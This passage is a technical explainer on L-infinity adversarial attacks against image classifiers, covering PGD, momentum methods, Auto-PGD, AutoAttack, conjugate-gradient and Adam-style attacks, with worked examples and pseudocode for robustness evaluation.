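# Momentum and adaptive per-coordinate step sizes in L-infinity projected gradient attacks

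## The L-infinity attack problem and why the standard step uses only the gradient's sign

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. Most work concerns image classifiers, neural networks that take the pixel values of a picture and return a probability for each class in a list. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) altered the answer of GoogLeNet, a large image classifier of the time, by changing each pixel value by about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record.

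Projected gradient attacks are the usual way to find such alterations. They start at or near the original image and change it in small steps. Each step uses the model's gradient (the rate at which the model's error grows as each pixel value changes), and the attack then pulls the image back inside a fixed limit. Researchers use these attacks chiefly to test defences, but also to build them through adversarial training, in which a network learns from attacked images. The standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), uses only the sign of each gradient entry. This choice has a short mathematical justification that is exact for a linear loss and approximate for a neural network.

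### The problem the attacker solves

Write x for the original image, a list of n numbers (one per pixel and colour channel), and y for its correct class. The perturbation δ is the difference between the attacked image and the original, so the model receives x + δ. A loss function L(x + δ, y) turns the model's output into a single number that grows as the model gives the correct class less probability. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of that probability. The attacker holds the model fixed and tries to solve

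maximise L(x + δ, y) over δ, with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every coordinate i and x + δ inside the valid pixel range.

The L-infinity norm of a vector is its largest absolute entry, so an attack with an L-infinity budget of ε can change all n coordinates of the image by up to ε at once. The allowed perturbed images fill a box centred on the original, with sides of length 2ε.

A common budget is 8/255. Image files store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so this budget lets every value move by up to eight levels, about 3% of the range. Some papers write it as ε = 8. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) uses budgets of 16 levels or fewer in most of its experiments, because people see such changes as faint noise, if they notice them at all.

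The attacker wants a wrong answer and uses the loss as a proxy for it, but this proxy can fail. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, describe a classifier so confident in the correct class that computer arithmetic rounded nearly every entry of the cross-entropy gradient to zero. PGD then had no direction to follow, so the model looked robust. Dividing the model's raw scores by a constant restored the gradient without changing any of its decisions, and the measured robustness dropped sharply.

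In a white-box attack, the attacker can compute the target model's own gradients. In a transfer attack, the attacker cannot inspect the target, so they compute the perturbation on another model, called the surrogate, and try the result on the target. This works because different networks often make the same mistakes on the same altered images. *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025) notes that this happens even when the networks' architectures and training data differ.

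### PGD, FGSM and I-FGSM

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made PGD the standard attack. Despite the word "descent", it climbs the loss:

1. Draw a starting perturbation δ at random from inside the box.
2. Compute g, the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, at x + δ. A positive gᵢ means that raising coordinate i raises the loss.
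3. Add α·sign(gᵢ) to each δᵢ, where α is the base step. Every coordinate with a nonzero gradient moves by exactly α, up or down.
4. Project: clip each δᵢ to the range from −ε to +ε, then clip x + δ to the valid pixel range.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for a set number of iterations.
6. Restart from a new random δ as often as the computing budget allows, and count the attack as successful if any run produces a wrong answer.

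Projection in general means moving to the nearest allowed point. For a box, that amounts to clipping each coordinate separately, which costs almost nothing.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues is the one-step case, which takes a single sign step of length ε from δ = 0. I-FGSM, which Kurakin and colleagues introduced as the "basic iterative method", repeats the sign step with clipping but starts from the clean image and does not restart. They moved each pixel value by one level per step and ran min(ε + 4, 1.25ε) steps. For a budget of eight levels that is ten steps, two more than a value needs to reach the edge of the box.

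The extra steps make the attack stronger. Mądry and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour images in ten classes, with a budget of eight levels. The network classified 87.3% of clean images correctly. FGSM cut that to 56.1%, seven PGD steps of two levels each to 50.0%, and twenty steps to 45.8%. Restarts also help. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, twenty restarts of a 40-step attack lowered accuracy from 93.2% to 90.4%.

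### Two measures that run in opposite directions

Those percentages are robust accuracies, meaning the share of images that the model still classifies correctly under attack. The attack success rate is the share of the same images that the model misclassifies under attack, so a robust accuracy of 45.8% is an attack success rate of 54.2%. A stronger attack gives a lower robust accuracy.

Some authors compute the success rate only over images that the model classified correctly before the attack. This excludes the 12.7% of images that the model had already misclassified, and the same attack then succeeds on about 47.5% of the rest. Success rates from different papers are therefore comparable only if they use the same denominator.

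Strictly, robust accuracy should count an image only if no perturbation in the box changes the model's answer. Checking this is computationally intractable (Doldo, Everett and colleagues, 2025, *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*), so any real attack gives an upper bound on the true figure. The bound can be loose. Croce and Hein ran a stronger set of attacks on more than 50 published models, and in all but one case they found lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, often by more than ten percentage points.

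The choice of network used to compute the attack matters at least as much as the number of steps. Mądry and colleagues' network kept 50.0% accuracy when they computed the seven-step attack on the network itself, and 64.2% when they computed it on an independently trained copy. It kept 86.0%, slightly below its accuracy on clean images, when they used a copy trained only on clean images.

### Where the sign comes from

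Suppose the attack has reached some point and may now move by a small step s, with no coordinate moving more than α. Close to the current point the loss is nearly linear:

L(x + δ + s, y) ≈ L(x + δ, y) + g₁s₁ + g₂s₂ + … + gₙsₙ.

The first term is fixed, so the best step maximises the sum. Each sᵢ appears in only one term of the sum, and its limit does not depend on the other coordinates, so the attacker can maximise each term separately. The product gᵢsᵢ is largest when sᵢ has the same sign as gᵢ and the largest allowed magnitude, α. Hence sᵢ = α·sign(gᵢ), and the predicted rise in loss is α(|g₁| + … + |gₙ|), or α‖g‖₁.

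The size of gᵢ does not affect the best step because the box limits each coordinate separately. Even a coordinate with a tiny gradient should therefore move as far as the box allows. Under a limit on Euclidean length, a longer move in one coordinate leaves less for the rest, so the best step is proportional to the gradient.

How well the sign step works depends on how accurate the linear approximation of the loss is. *Improved robustness to adversarial examples using Lipschitz regularization of the loss* (2018) puts the approximation error at order ε² for a sign step of length ε, against a gain of order ε. Halving the step halves the gain but cuts the error to about a quarter, which is why taking many small steps and recomputing the gradient at each one works better than taking a single long step.

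### Why a linear loss sends every coordinate to the edge

Now suppose the loss were linear over the whole budget, with the same gradient g everywhere in the box. The same argument applies with ε in place of α. The best perturbation is δ = ε·sign(g), a corner of the box, and the total gain is ε‖g‖₁. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) derives this as one case of a general rule that pairs each norm with a dual norm. A coordinate whose perturbation has reached +ε or −ε is saturated, and at the corner every coordinate is. A coordinate that has moved in the right direction but stopped short gives up

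|gᵢ|(ε − |δᵢ|)

of the available loss. If it has moved the wrong way, the minus sign becomes a plus.

For logistic regression, a linear classifier with two classes, the corner is the worst perturbation in the box. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one to tell threes from sevens, and this attack raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99% at a budget of 0.25 on a 0-to-1 scale. They also noted that with n coordinates and an average gradient size of m, the gain is εmn. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 coordinates, so many negligible changes can add up to a large one.

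Neural networks are not linear over the whole budget. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that they are less linear along the FGSM direction than along random ones. Strong attacks still end up close to corners of the L-infinity ball. Moon, An and Song (2019), in *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization*, ran PGD to convergence on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network at a budget of eight pixel levels and found most coordinates at ±ε. *Square Attack* (2019), which describes a gradient-free attack, reports the same pattern in successful perturbations. The iterations therefore mostly determine which of the 2ⁿ corners the attack ends near, where n is the number of coordinates.

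Saturating more coordinates does not always make an attack stronger, though. *Rethinking PGD Attack* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compared three seven-step attacks on a robust CIFAR-10 model at ε = 8/255, after tuning the step size of each. Ordinary PGD put 86.9% of coordinates at the edge and left 43.19% robust accuracy. PGD with the raw gradient in place of its sign put 59.1% there and left 44.54%, so it was weaker, as the corner argument predicts. A third version accumulates raw gradients in an unclipped running total and clips only the copy that goes into the model. It saturated 70.6% of coordinates and left 42.88%, slightly beating ordinary PGD, so presumably some coordinates contribute more to the attack when they are not at the edge.

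None of this makes much difference on undefended models. Doldo and colleagues needed a median of three steps of length ε/4, starting from zero perturbation, to fool an ordinary ResNet-50 (a widely used image network) at ε = 4/255. Three steps of that length can change each coordinate by at most three quarters of ε. Comparisons between attacks are therefore informative mainly on models that resist them.

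### A step with three coordinates

Suppose an input has three coordinates, a constant gradient of (4, 1, 0.1), and a perturbation budget of eight levels, where one level is 1/255. A raw-gradient attack and a sign attack both start from zero perturbation and move their fastest coordinate by two levels per step. The raw-gradient attack moves each coordinate in proportion to its gradient, while the sign attack moves all three by two levels.

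| | Coordinate 1 | Coordinate 2 | Coordinate 3 | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 4 | 1 | 0.1 | |
| One raw-gradient step | 2 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.033 |
| One sign step | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.040 |
| Four raw-gradient steps | 8 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.133 |
| Four sign steps | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0.160 |

After four steps the sign attack has reached the best corner, but the raw-gradient attack has saturated only the first coordinate. It would need 16 steps to saturate the second and 160 to saturate the third. By the formula, its shortfall after four steps, in units of 1/255, is 1 × (8 − 2) = 6 from the second coordinate and 0.1 × (8 − 0.2) = 0.78 from the third, for a total of 6.78/255 ≈ 0.027. The third coordinate contributes little here, but a real image may have thousands like it.

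A longer raw step would close the gap. If the step is 160 times longer, projection clips the first two coordinates to eight levels and the third just reaches eight, so the attack reaches the same corner in one step. But clipping removes the coordinates' relative sizes, which were the reason for using the raw gradient. The right length is also hard to guess in advance, because gradients with respect to the input are usually small. Yang and colleagues searched raw step sizes from 1 to 30,000, but for sign steps they needed to try only values between 0.2ε and 2ε. Mądry and colleagues said they added the sign because it makes the step size easier to choose.

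### What the sign discards

The first thing lost by using only the sign is the relative size of the gradient's entries. In the example, coordinates 1 and 3 move equally far although their gradients differ by a factor of 40. This is correct for a linear loss. In a network, however, the gradient shifts as the image changes, and a small entry is more likely than a large one to change sign within the next few steps, so a full-length move in that coordinate is riskier. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of attacks, lists several methods that try to keep the gradient's size for similar reasons.

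The sign step also discards information about how consistent each coordinate's gradient is over time. Suppose one coordinate has had gradients of +1, +1, +1, +1 over four steps and another +1, −1, +1, −1. Away from the edge of the box, four sign steps of size α move the first coordinate by 4α and return the second to where it began. At the edge, such reversals can become a loop. Doldo and colleagues found that PGD with a fixed step often ends up cycling among the same few points on the boundary, and once it revisits a point it can never leave the cycle. In one two-point cycle on a CIFAR-10 model, the cosine similarity between successive sign vectors settled near 0.7, meaning about 15% of coordinates reversed at every step while the rest pushed against the limit. Croce and Hein designed Auto-PGD, which shortens its step when progress stalls, partly to escape such cycles.

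Both losses are visible in one line of algebra. For any nonzero gradient entry,

sign(gᵢ) = gᵢ / √(gᵢ²),

so the sign step is a gradient step in which each coordinate has its own divisor, the size of its current gradient. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) uses this identity to argue for replacing the divisor with one built from accumulated gradients. A coordinate whose current gradient is small by its own past standards then takes a shorter step. Adam, an optimiser common in neural-network training, has a divisor of this type, and momentum makes the matching change above the line, where an average of past gradients takes the place of the current one.

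## Momentum over normalised gradients, and Auto-PGD's single step size for all coordinates

The simplest way to use past gradients is to add them up and take the sign of the total. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017) added this to I-FGSM in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* and called the result the momentum iterative fast gradient sign method (MI-FGSM). They used it to win both attack tracks of the NIPS 2017 adversarial-example competition.

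### MI-FGSM step by step

The attack keeps one extra array, the normalised momentum m, with an entry for every coordinate. It starts from the clean image with m = 0 and repeats four operations T times:

1. Compute the gradient g at the current image x + δ.
2. Divide g by its L1 norm, ‖g‖₁, which is the sum of the absolute values of its entries.
3. Update the running sum: m ← μ·m + g/‖g‖₁, where μ is the decay factor.
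4. Add α·sign(mᵢ) to each δᵢ, with α = ε/T.

The T steps of length ε/T add up to ε, so the perturbation cannot leave the box, and the attack needs no clipping except to keep pixel values valid. Many implementations take longer steps and clip the perturbation to the box. The attack reduces to I-FGSM when μ = 0. When μ = 1, the value Dong and colleagues chose, m is the unweighted sum of all normalised gradients so far.

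They chose that value by attacking Inception v3, an image classifier, with μ from 0 to 2 and testing the perturbations on three other networks. Success on those networks peaked at around μ = 1. It probably falls off on both sides because of how the sum weights past gradients. A gradient that is k steps old has weight μᵏ, so with a small μ old gradients count for little and the attack behaves like I-FGSM. With μ = 2 and ten steps, the first gradient has weight 512 in the final sum and the other nine have 511 between them. If a coordinate's normalised gradients are all about the same size, the first one therefore fixes its direction for the whole run, and the attack amounts to a single FGSM step.

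### Why the gradients need normalising

I-FGSM does not need the division in step 2, because dividing a gradient by a positive number does not change its signs. The division matters only when the attack adds gradients from different iterations. Dong and colleagues included it because they noticed that gradient sizes varied between iterations.

The cross-entropy loss makes this variation easy to produce. With two classes, its gradient is

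g = (1 − p)·(∇z₂ − ∇z₁),

where p is the probability that the model gives the correct class, and z₁ and z₂ are the model's raw scores for the correct and the wrong class. Suppose the attack pushes p from 0.999 down to 0.1. The factor 1 − p then grows from 0.001 to 0.9, so the gradient becomes 900 times larger even if the scores respond to the pixels exactly as before. In an unnormalised sum the late gradients would swamp the early ones, and momentum would have almost no memory of the first steps. After normalisation, every iteration contributes the same total amount to m. Dong and colleagues say that any other measure of the gradient's size would serve as well as the L1 norm.

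### A coordinate that keeps changing its mind

The effect of momentum is clearest in a coordinate whose gradient flips sign. The table shows two coordinates over six steps with μ = 1. For simplicity, the I-FGSM and MI-FGSM runs use the same gradients, rescaled so that a typical entry is 1. Displacements are in units of α.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Noisy coordinate:** gradient | +1.0 | −0.6 | +0.8 | −0.5 | +0.9 | −0.7 |
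| Running sum m | 1.0 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 1.6 | 0.9 |
| Displacement, I-FGSM | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Displacement, MI-FGSM | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| **Reversing coordinate:** gradient | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Running sum m | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Displacement, I-FGSM | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Displacement, MI-FGSM | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

On the noisy coordinate, the positive gradients are larger than the negative ones. I-FGSM uses only their signs and ends where it began, while MI-FGSM accumulates the gradients and moves the full six steps in the positive direction. Momentum hurts on the reversing coordinate, where the gradient stays negative after step 3 but the accumulated sum remains positive for two more steps. MI-FGSM therefore keeps moving the wrong way and is still on the wrong side at step 6.

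Momentum handles gradient flips of exactly equal size less well. With gradients of +1, −1, +1, −1 and μ = 0.9, m runs 1, −0.1, 0.91, −0.18, so the coordinate keeps oscillating at full step length. The sum correctly shrinks towards zero on the even steps, but taking its sign turns −0.1 into a move of length α. MI-FGSM therefore improves the direction of each move but doesn't change its length.

Dong and colleagues measured the steadying effect over 1,000 images and found that successive perturbations had higher average cosine similarity with momentum than without. They argue that steadier updates help an attack to escape poor local maxima, regions of high loss that exist in one network but not in others, and so to transfer better. They also suggest that transfer improves because steadier updates give the perturbation a larger L2 norm. That fits the choice of α = ε/T, since a coordinate then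 reaches the edge of the box only if all T of its steps have the same sign. The two explanations are hard to separate because momentum has both effects at once.

### The Nesterov variant, and a factor of 150,528

Lin, Song and colleagues (2019) introduced NI-FGSM in *Nesterov Accelerated Gradient and Scale Invariance for Adversarial Attacks*. It computes the gradient at the look-ahead point x + δ + α·μ·m instead of at x + δ. Like MI-FGSM, it then normalises the gradient, accumulates it into the momentum and takes a sign step from x + δ.

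For this variant, both papers divide the gradient by its L1 norm, as does the ARES library from Tsinghua University. Torchattacks, a library of attacks for PyTorch, and an archived TensorFlow attack on GitHub instead divide by the gradient's mean absolute value.

The L1 norm is n times the mean absolute value, where n is the number of coordinates. A 224×224 colour image has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 coordinates, so dividing by the mean makes every entry of m 150,528 times larger than the papers' formula does. This does not affect MI-FGSM, because scaling every entry by the same positive factor leaves the signs unchanged.

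In NI-FGSM, the size of m sets the length of the look-ahead jump. Lin and colleagues used a budget of 16 pixel levels and steps of 1.6 levels. With μ = 1, the L1 norm of m is at most 9 after nine steps. Under the printed formula, the jump therefore averages at most 1.6 × 9 / 150,528, or about 0.0001 levels, over the image's 150,528 coordinates, and the attack would be almost identical to MI-FGSM. Under mean normalisation, the jump can average 14.4 levels, nearly the whole budget. The NI-FGSM code in Torchattacks uses mean normalisation and feeds the look-ahead image to the model without clipping it.

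The same factor matters in any attack that combines m with a fixed constant, as Adam does in its divisor. Anyone who copies such a constant between codebases needs to know which normalisation it was used with.

Taking the sign can also hide bugs. In *Attack > Evasion > Momentum Iterative Method*, a bug report on an open-source attack library, eliegoudout (2024) concluded that the library's momentum attack was really only the basic iterative method. Such a bug is easy to miss because an attack with broken momentum still takes sensible sign steps and fools models. eliegoudout suggested adding a test with a different decay value.

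### Auto-PGD

MI-FGSM uses a fixed step size, which Croce and Hein saw as a main reason why PGD overestimates robustness. PGD's results depend heavily on the chosen step size, and for most values the loss levels off after a few iterations, so running it longer helps little. Croce and Hein's Auto-PGD (APGD) sets the step size automatically, and the user chooses only the number of iterations, N.

Each iteration after the first has two parts. Write δₖ for the perturbation after k steps and "clip" for the projection:

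z = clip(δₖ + α·sign(g))

δₖ₊₁ = clip(δₖ + 0.75·(z − δₖ) + 0.25·(δₖ − δₖ₋₁))

The first line is an ordinary PGD step. The second takes three quarters of that step and adds a quarter of the previous move. This momentum acts on the image's positions, whereas MI-FGSM accumulates gradients. The moves are already in pixel units, so they need no normalisation.

The step size starts at α = 2ε, the full width of the box, so the first step carries every coordinate with a nonzero gradient to an edge, wherever it starts. Suppose a coordinate starts at 0, moves to +ε, and then its gradient changes sign. An ordinary step would take it to −ε, but the momentum rule takes it to ε − 0.75 × 2ε + 0.25 × ε = −0.25ε, near the middle of its range.

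Large steps explore the box, and small ones refine a good point. Auto-PGD moves from the first to the second by halving α at certain checkpoints, if the search is going badly. The first checkpoint comes after 22% of the iterations. Each later interval is three percentage points shorter than the one before, down to a minimum of 6%. For N = 100 the checkpoints fall at iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At each of them the attack halves α if either of two conditions holds:

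1. Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
2. The attack did not halve α at the last checkpoint, and the best loss found so far has not improved since then.

The second condition catches runs that cycle without improving their best loss, which the first condition can miss. For example, a run that loops through the same five points, with the loss rising four times and then falling once, passes the first test because the loss rises on about 80% of steps. Without the second condition, it would loop forever.

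After halving the step size α, the attack also returns to the point with the highest loss so far, so that the finer search happens around the best candidate. A 100-step run can use at most seven halvings, because one at iteration 99 comes too late to matter. Seven halvings reduce α from 2ε to ε/64. If ε is eight pixel levels, α falls from 16 levels to an eighth of a level.

The schedule depends on N, so a 100-step run differs from the first 100 steps of a 1,000-step run. With more steps, the loss climbs more slowly and ends higher because the attack spends longer exploring. Very short runs place checkpoints close together. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used ten-step Auto-PGD to generate training images. By the published formula, most checkpoints in a ten-step run are one iteration apart, and at those checkpoints a single step that fails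 to raise the loss is enough to halve α.

### One number for every coordinate

Auto-PGD adapts only one step size per image. The Torchattacks implementation stores α as one value per image in the batch and multiplies it by that image's whole array of gradient signs, so a coordinate that has reversed direction at every step gets the same α as one that has never reversed.

Momentum does introduce some difference between coordinates. Away from the edges, a coordinate whose gradient sign stays constant settles into moves of length d = α, the solution of d = 0.75α + 0.25d. If the sign alternates at every step, each move opposes the previous one, so d = 0.75α − 0.25d, which gives d = 0.6α. An oscillating coordinate thus moves 60% as far per step as a consistent one, whatever its past gradient sizes, because the update rule doesn't use them.

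The checkpoint tests use only the loss, so oscillation in a minority of coordinates can shorten the step for all of them. The shorter step does not harm coordinates already at their limit, as most were in the cycles that Doldo and colleagues described, but it slows those still moving steadily towards it.

### The two losses

Croce and Hein ran Auto-PGD with two losses. One is cross-entropy, whose gradient can vanish when a model is very confident. The other, which they designed to avoid this, is the difference of logits ratio (DLR). Logits are the raw class scores before the model turns them into probabilities:

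DLR = −(score of the correct class − highest score among the other classes) / (highest score − third-highest score)

If a model gives three classes scores of 10, 7 and 4, and the first class is correct, the DLR loss is −3/6 = −0.5. The loss is positive only when another class scores higher than the correct one. Multiplying all the scores by 100 leaves the loss at −0.5, because the factor cancels. The DLR loss needs at least three classes.

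A targeted version of the loss pushes the image towards a chosen wrong class t. Its numerator is the gap between the scores of the correct class and t, and its denominator uses the average of the third- and fourth-highest scores. Running it once per target takes longer, but it lowered robust accuracy further than the untargeted loss on almost every model tested outside MNIST.

### AutoAttack

AutoAttack, from the same paper, combines Auto-PGD with two older attacks of different kinds:

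- Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss, one run.
- Auto-PGD with the targeted DLR loss, one run for each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes.
- FAB, which uses gradients to look for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer, also against nine targets.
- Square Attack, a random search that needs only the model's output scores, with 5,000 queries.

Each run of a gradient-based attack uses 100 iterations, and all other settings are the same for every model. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

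The ensemble helps because the attacks fail on different images. On one CIFAR-10 defence, FAB fooled the model on none of the images it had classified correctly, leaving accuracy at 79.28%. Auto-PGD left 39.99% with cross-entropy and 32.34% with targeted DLR, while Square Attack left 20.44%. Together they left 18.50%, so Auto-PGD must have fooled the model on some images where Square Attack failed. Across all the deterministic models in the study, the targeted DLR run was never more than 12 points behind the best single attack, while the cross-entropy run was up to 89 points behind.

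Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimal test for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack. It still has that role in 2026. Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, describe it as the common test for deterministic CIFAR classifiers, with results going to RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust models. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) attributes its appeal to its fixed settings, automatic convergence checks and mix of attacks. If these convergence checks are the checkpoint tests above, the term overstates what they do, because they detect a stalled search, and a search can stall well short of the maximum.

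Researchers often complain that the ensemble takes too much compute, and some trim it. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) omits FAB because it is much weaker than the other attacks, and uses a quarter of the CIFAR test images. It reports that the resulting accuracies are about 0.5% higher than the official leaderboard scores, which matters when comparing two defences that differ by less than that.

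*Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD* (Al-Najjar and Jelasity, 2026) reports that, on one CIFAR-10 network, the targeted DLR attack took 1,938 seconds and left 67.29% robust accuracy, while the untargeted one took 276 seconds and left 68.23%. Using cross-entropy for the initial gradient and DLR for the rest lowered the untargeted attack's result to 67.67% in the same 276 seconds. The initial gradient can have this effect because it decides which corner the opening step of 2ε lands on. Further refining the first few steps lowered robust accuracy to 67.44%.

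Models with random components can give different answers on two runs with the same image, so AutoAttack has a randomised variant that averages the gradient over several evaluations at each point, 20 in Croce and Hein's experiments. Habibi and colleagues used this variant on a network whose internal state starts from random values, and they treat standard leaderboard scores only as context for their own. Confidence in any fixed protocol is weakest for defences like these. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, calls the state of reliable evaluation "contested and evolving", partly because wrong gradients through random image-cleaning steps have made some defences look stronger than they are.

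### Auto Conjugate Gradient

Yamamura, Sato and colleagues (2022), in *Diversified Adversarial Attacks based on Conjugate Gradient Method*, kept Auto-PGD's step-size rule and changed the direction of the step. Their Auto Conjugate Gradient attack (ACG) borrows from a classical method for solving linear equations. It maintains a search direction s, which starts as the first gradient, and updates it with

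s_new = g_new + β·s_old, where β = −(g_new · y)/(s_old · y) and y = g_old − g_new.

The dots are inner products. The attack then moves every coordinate by α·sign(s_new). If the denominator is zero, it sets β = 0 and takes an ordinary sign step.

This looks like momentum with a decay factor, β, that the attack recalculates at every iteration and that may even be negative. It also makes normalisation unnecessary, because if s_old were ten times longer, β would be ten times smaller and their product would not change. The old direction is therefore always scaled to suit the new gradient.

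The formula for β makes s_new perpendicular to y, the change in the gradient over the last move. For a quadratic function and exact steps, moving along the new direction therefore does not undo the progress made along the previous one. For example, if the old gradient and direction are both (2, 1) and the new gradient is (−1, 2), then y = (3, −1), β = 5/5 = 1, and the new direction is (−1, 2) + (2, 1) = (1, 3). An ordinary sign step would now move the first coordinate down, but ACG keeps moving it up.

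Taking the sign turns (1, 3) into (1, 1), which is no longer perpendicular to y, so the classical guarantee does not carry over to the L-infinity attack and the case for ACG is empirical. With equal numbers of iterations and restarts, ACG had a higher success rate than Auto-PGD on 63 of 64 robust models, at nearly the same running time. Yamamura and colleagues attribute this to a more varied search, in which the image moves further between steps and the wrong class with the highest score changes more often. Like Auto-PGD, ACG gives every coordinate the same step size, regardless of the size of that coordinate's past gradients.

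## Dividing each coordinate by the size of its past gradients

Auto-PGD and ACG change the step size over time but use one value for the whole image. Optimisers that train neural networks have long given each weight its own step size, by dividing the weight's gradient by a running measure of the size of its past gradients. The same division works in an attack, with pixel values in place of weights. An Adam-style attack multiplies the base step α by a ratio r = m/√v, where m is an average of past gradients and v, the second moment, is an average of their squares, both kept separately for each coordinate.

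### From AdaGrad to Adam

*On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond* (Reddi, Kale and Kumar, 2019) describes these optimisers with a single template. At step t, the optimiser computes m from the gradients so far and v from their squares, takes a step of αₜ·m/√v, and projects the result back into the allowed region. The methods differ mainly in how they average the gradients and their squares. An attack adds the step to raise the loss, instead of subtracting it as in training.

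AdaGrad, the first popular method of this type, uses the current gradient as m and the plain average of all squares so far as v:

vₜ = (g₁² + … + gₜ²)/t

δ ← clip(δ + (α/√t)·gₜ/√vₜ)

The factors of t cancel, so each coordinate moves by α·gₜ/√(g₁² + … + gₜ²). The first move is a sign step. If the gradient stays constant, the moves are α, 0.71α, 0.58α, 0.5α and so on, whatever the gradient's size. The first ten add up to 5.02α. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* runs an AdaGrad attack for ten steps with α = ε/10. By its formula, even a coordinate with a constant gradient moves only about ε/2 in total, whereas I-FGSM would move it the full ε.

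RMSProp replaces the plain average with an exponential one, v ← β·v + (1 − β)·g², in which a squared gradient from k steps ago has weight (1 − β)βᵏ. The influence of old gradients therefore fades, and the divisor can shrink again when gradients do. The drawback is that v starts at zero, so after one step it equals only (1 − β)g², and the first move is 1/√(1 − β) times the base step α, or 31.6α for β = 0.999.

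*Adam* (Kingma and Ba, 2014) added momentum to the numerator and a correction for this start-up error. If a coordinate's squared gradients all equal g², then v after t steps is (1 − β₂ᵗ)g², so dividing it by 1 − β₂ᵗ restores g². The same correction, with β₁, applies to m. The defaults are β₁ = 0.9 for the gradients, β₂ = 0.999 for their squares, and τ = 10⁻⁸, a small constant that prevents division by zero.

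Most transfer attacks take about ten steps, but β₂ = 0.999 was chosen for training runs of many thousands of steps. After ten steps, the oldest squared gradient has 99.1% of the newest one's weight, so Adam's bias-corrected v is nearly the plain average of the squared gradients, as in AdaGrad. In an attack this short, Adam differs from AdaGrad mainly because it uses momentum and doesn't shrink the base step by 1/√t.

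### An L-infinity Adam attack in full

The attack needs two extra arrays the size of the image. All operations on m, v and δ act on each entry separately.

```
δ ← 0, or a random point in the box
m ← 0;  v ← 0
for t = 1, 2, …, T:
    g ← gradient of L(x + δ, y) with respect to the input
    g ← g / ‖g‖₁                      (optional)
    m ← β₁·m + (1 − β₁)·g
    v ← β₂·v + (1 − β₂)·g²
    m̂ ← m / (1 − β₁ᵗ)
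    v̂ ← v / (1 − β₂ᵗ)
    δ ← δ + α·m̂ / (√v̂ + τ)
    δ ← clip(δ, −ε, +ε)
    δ ← clip(x + δ, 0, 1) − x
return the x + δ with the highest loss so far
```

Dividing by ‖g‖₁ is optional because multiplying every gradient by the same constant scales m̂ and √v̂ equally, leaving Adam's ratio unchanged. The division still helps when the gradient's overall size changes during the attack, as it does under cross-entropy. Without it, a 900-fold growth in the gradient affects each coordinate's ratio like a sudden spike.

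For the division to affect the step, the attack must not take the sign at the end. The divisor √v̂ is positive, so m̂/√v̂ has the same sign as m̂, and an Adam attack that ends by taking the sign is the same as a momentum sign attack.

Researchers have used such attacks since at least 2019. *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019) replaced the sign with Adam in its evaluations, using a base step of 0.1 for the first 100 steps of an untargeted attack, 0.01 for the next 50 and 0.001 for the last 50. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a step of 0.1 is longer than the full width of the box at ε = 8/255, so the early steps can cross the box, much as Auto-PGD's first steps do. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks with Better Optimizer* (2020) also dropped the sign, and used step sizes that shrink over the attack and are rescaled to add up to a fixed total. Adam's default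 training step of 0.001 would be far too short for a ten-step attack, since ten steps add up to only about 2.5 pixel levels.

The update can also use estimated gradients. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep OCR Systems*, attacked DeepSeek-OCR, a model that reads text from page images, while seeing only the text it returned. They estimated g by adding random noise to the image and comparing the outputs, then applied the bias-corrected Adam step and the same two clips. In a pilot, none of the nine pages they finished met their success threshold, so the experiment shows that the procedure runs but gives little evidence of how strong it is.

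### Why the projection is still clipping

The template of Reddi and colleagues does not use ordinary projection. After a step to a point z, it returns the allowed point u that minimises a weighted distance,

√v₁·(u₁ − z₁)² + √v₂·(u₂ − z₂)² + … + √vₙ·(uₙ − zₙ)²,

so a coordinate with a history of large gradients counts for more. If this gave a different answer from clipping, the pseudocode above would not be the algorithm that the theory describes.

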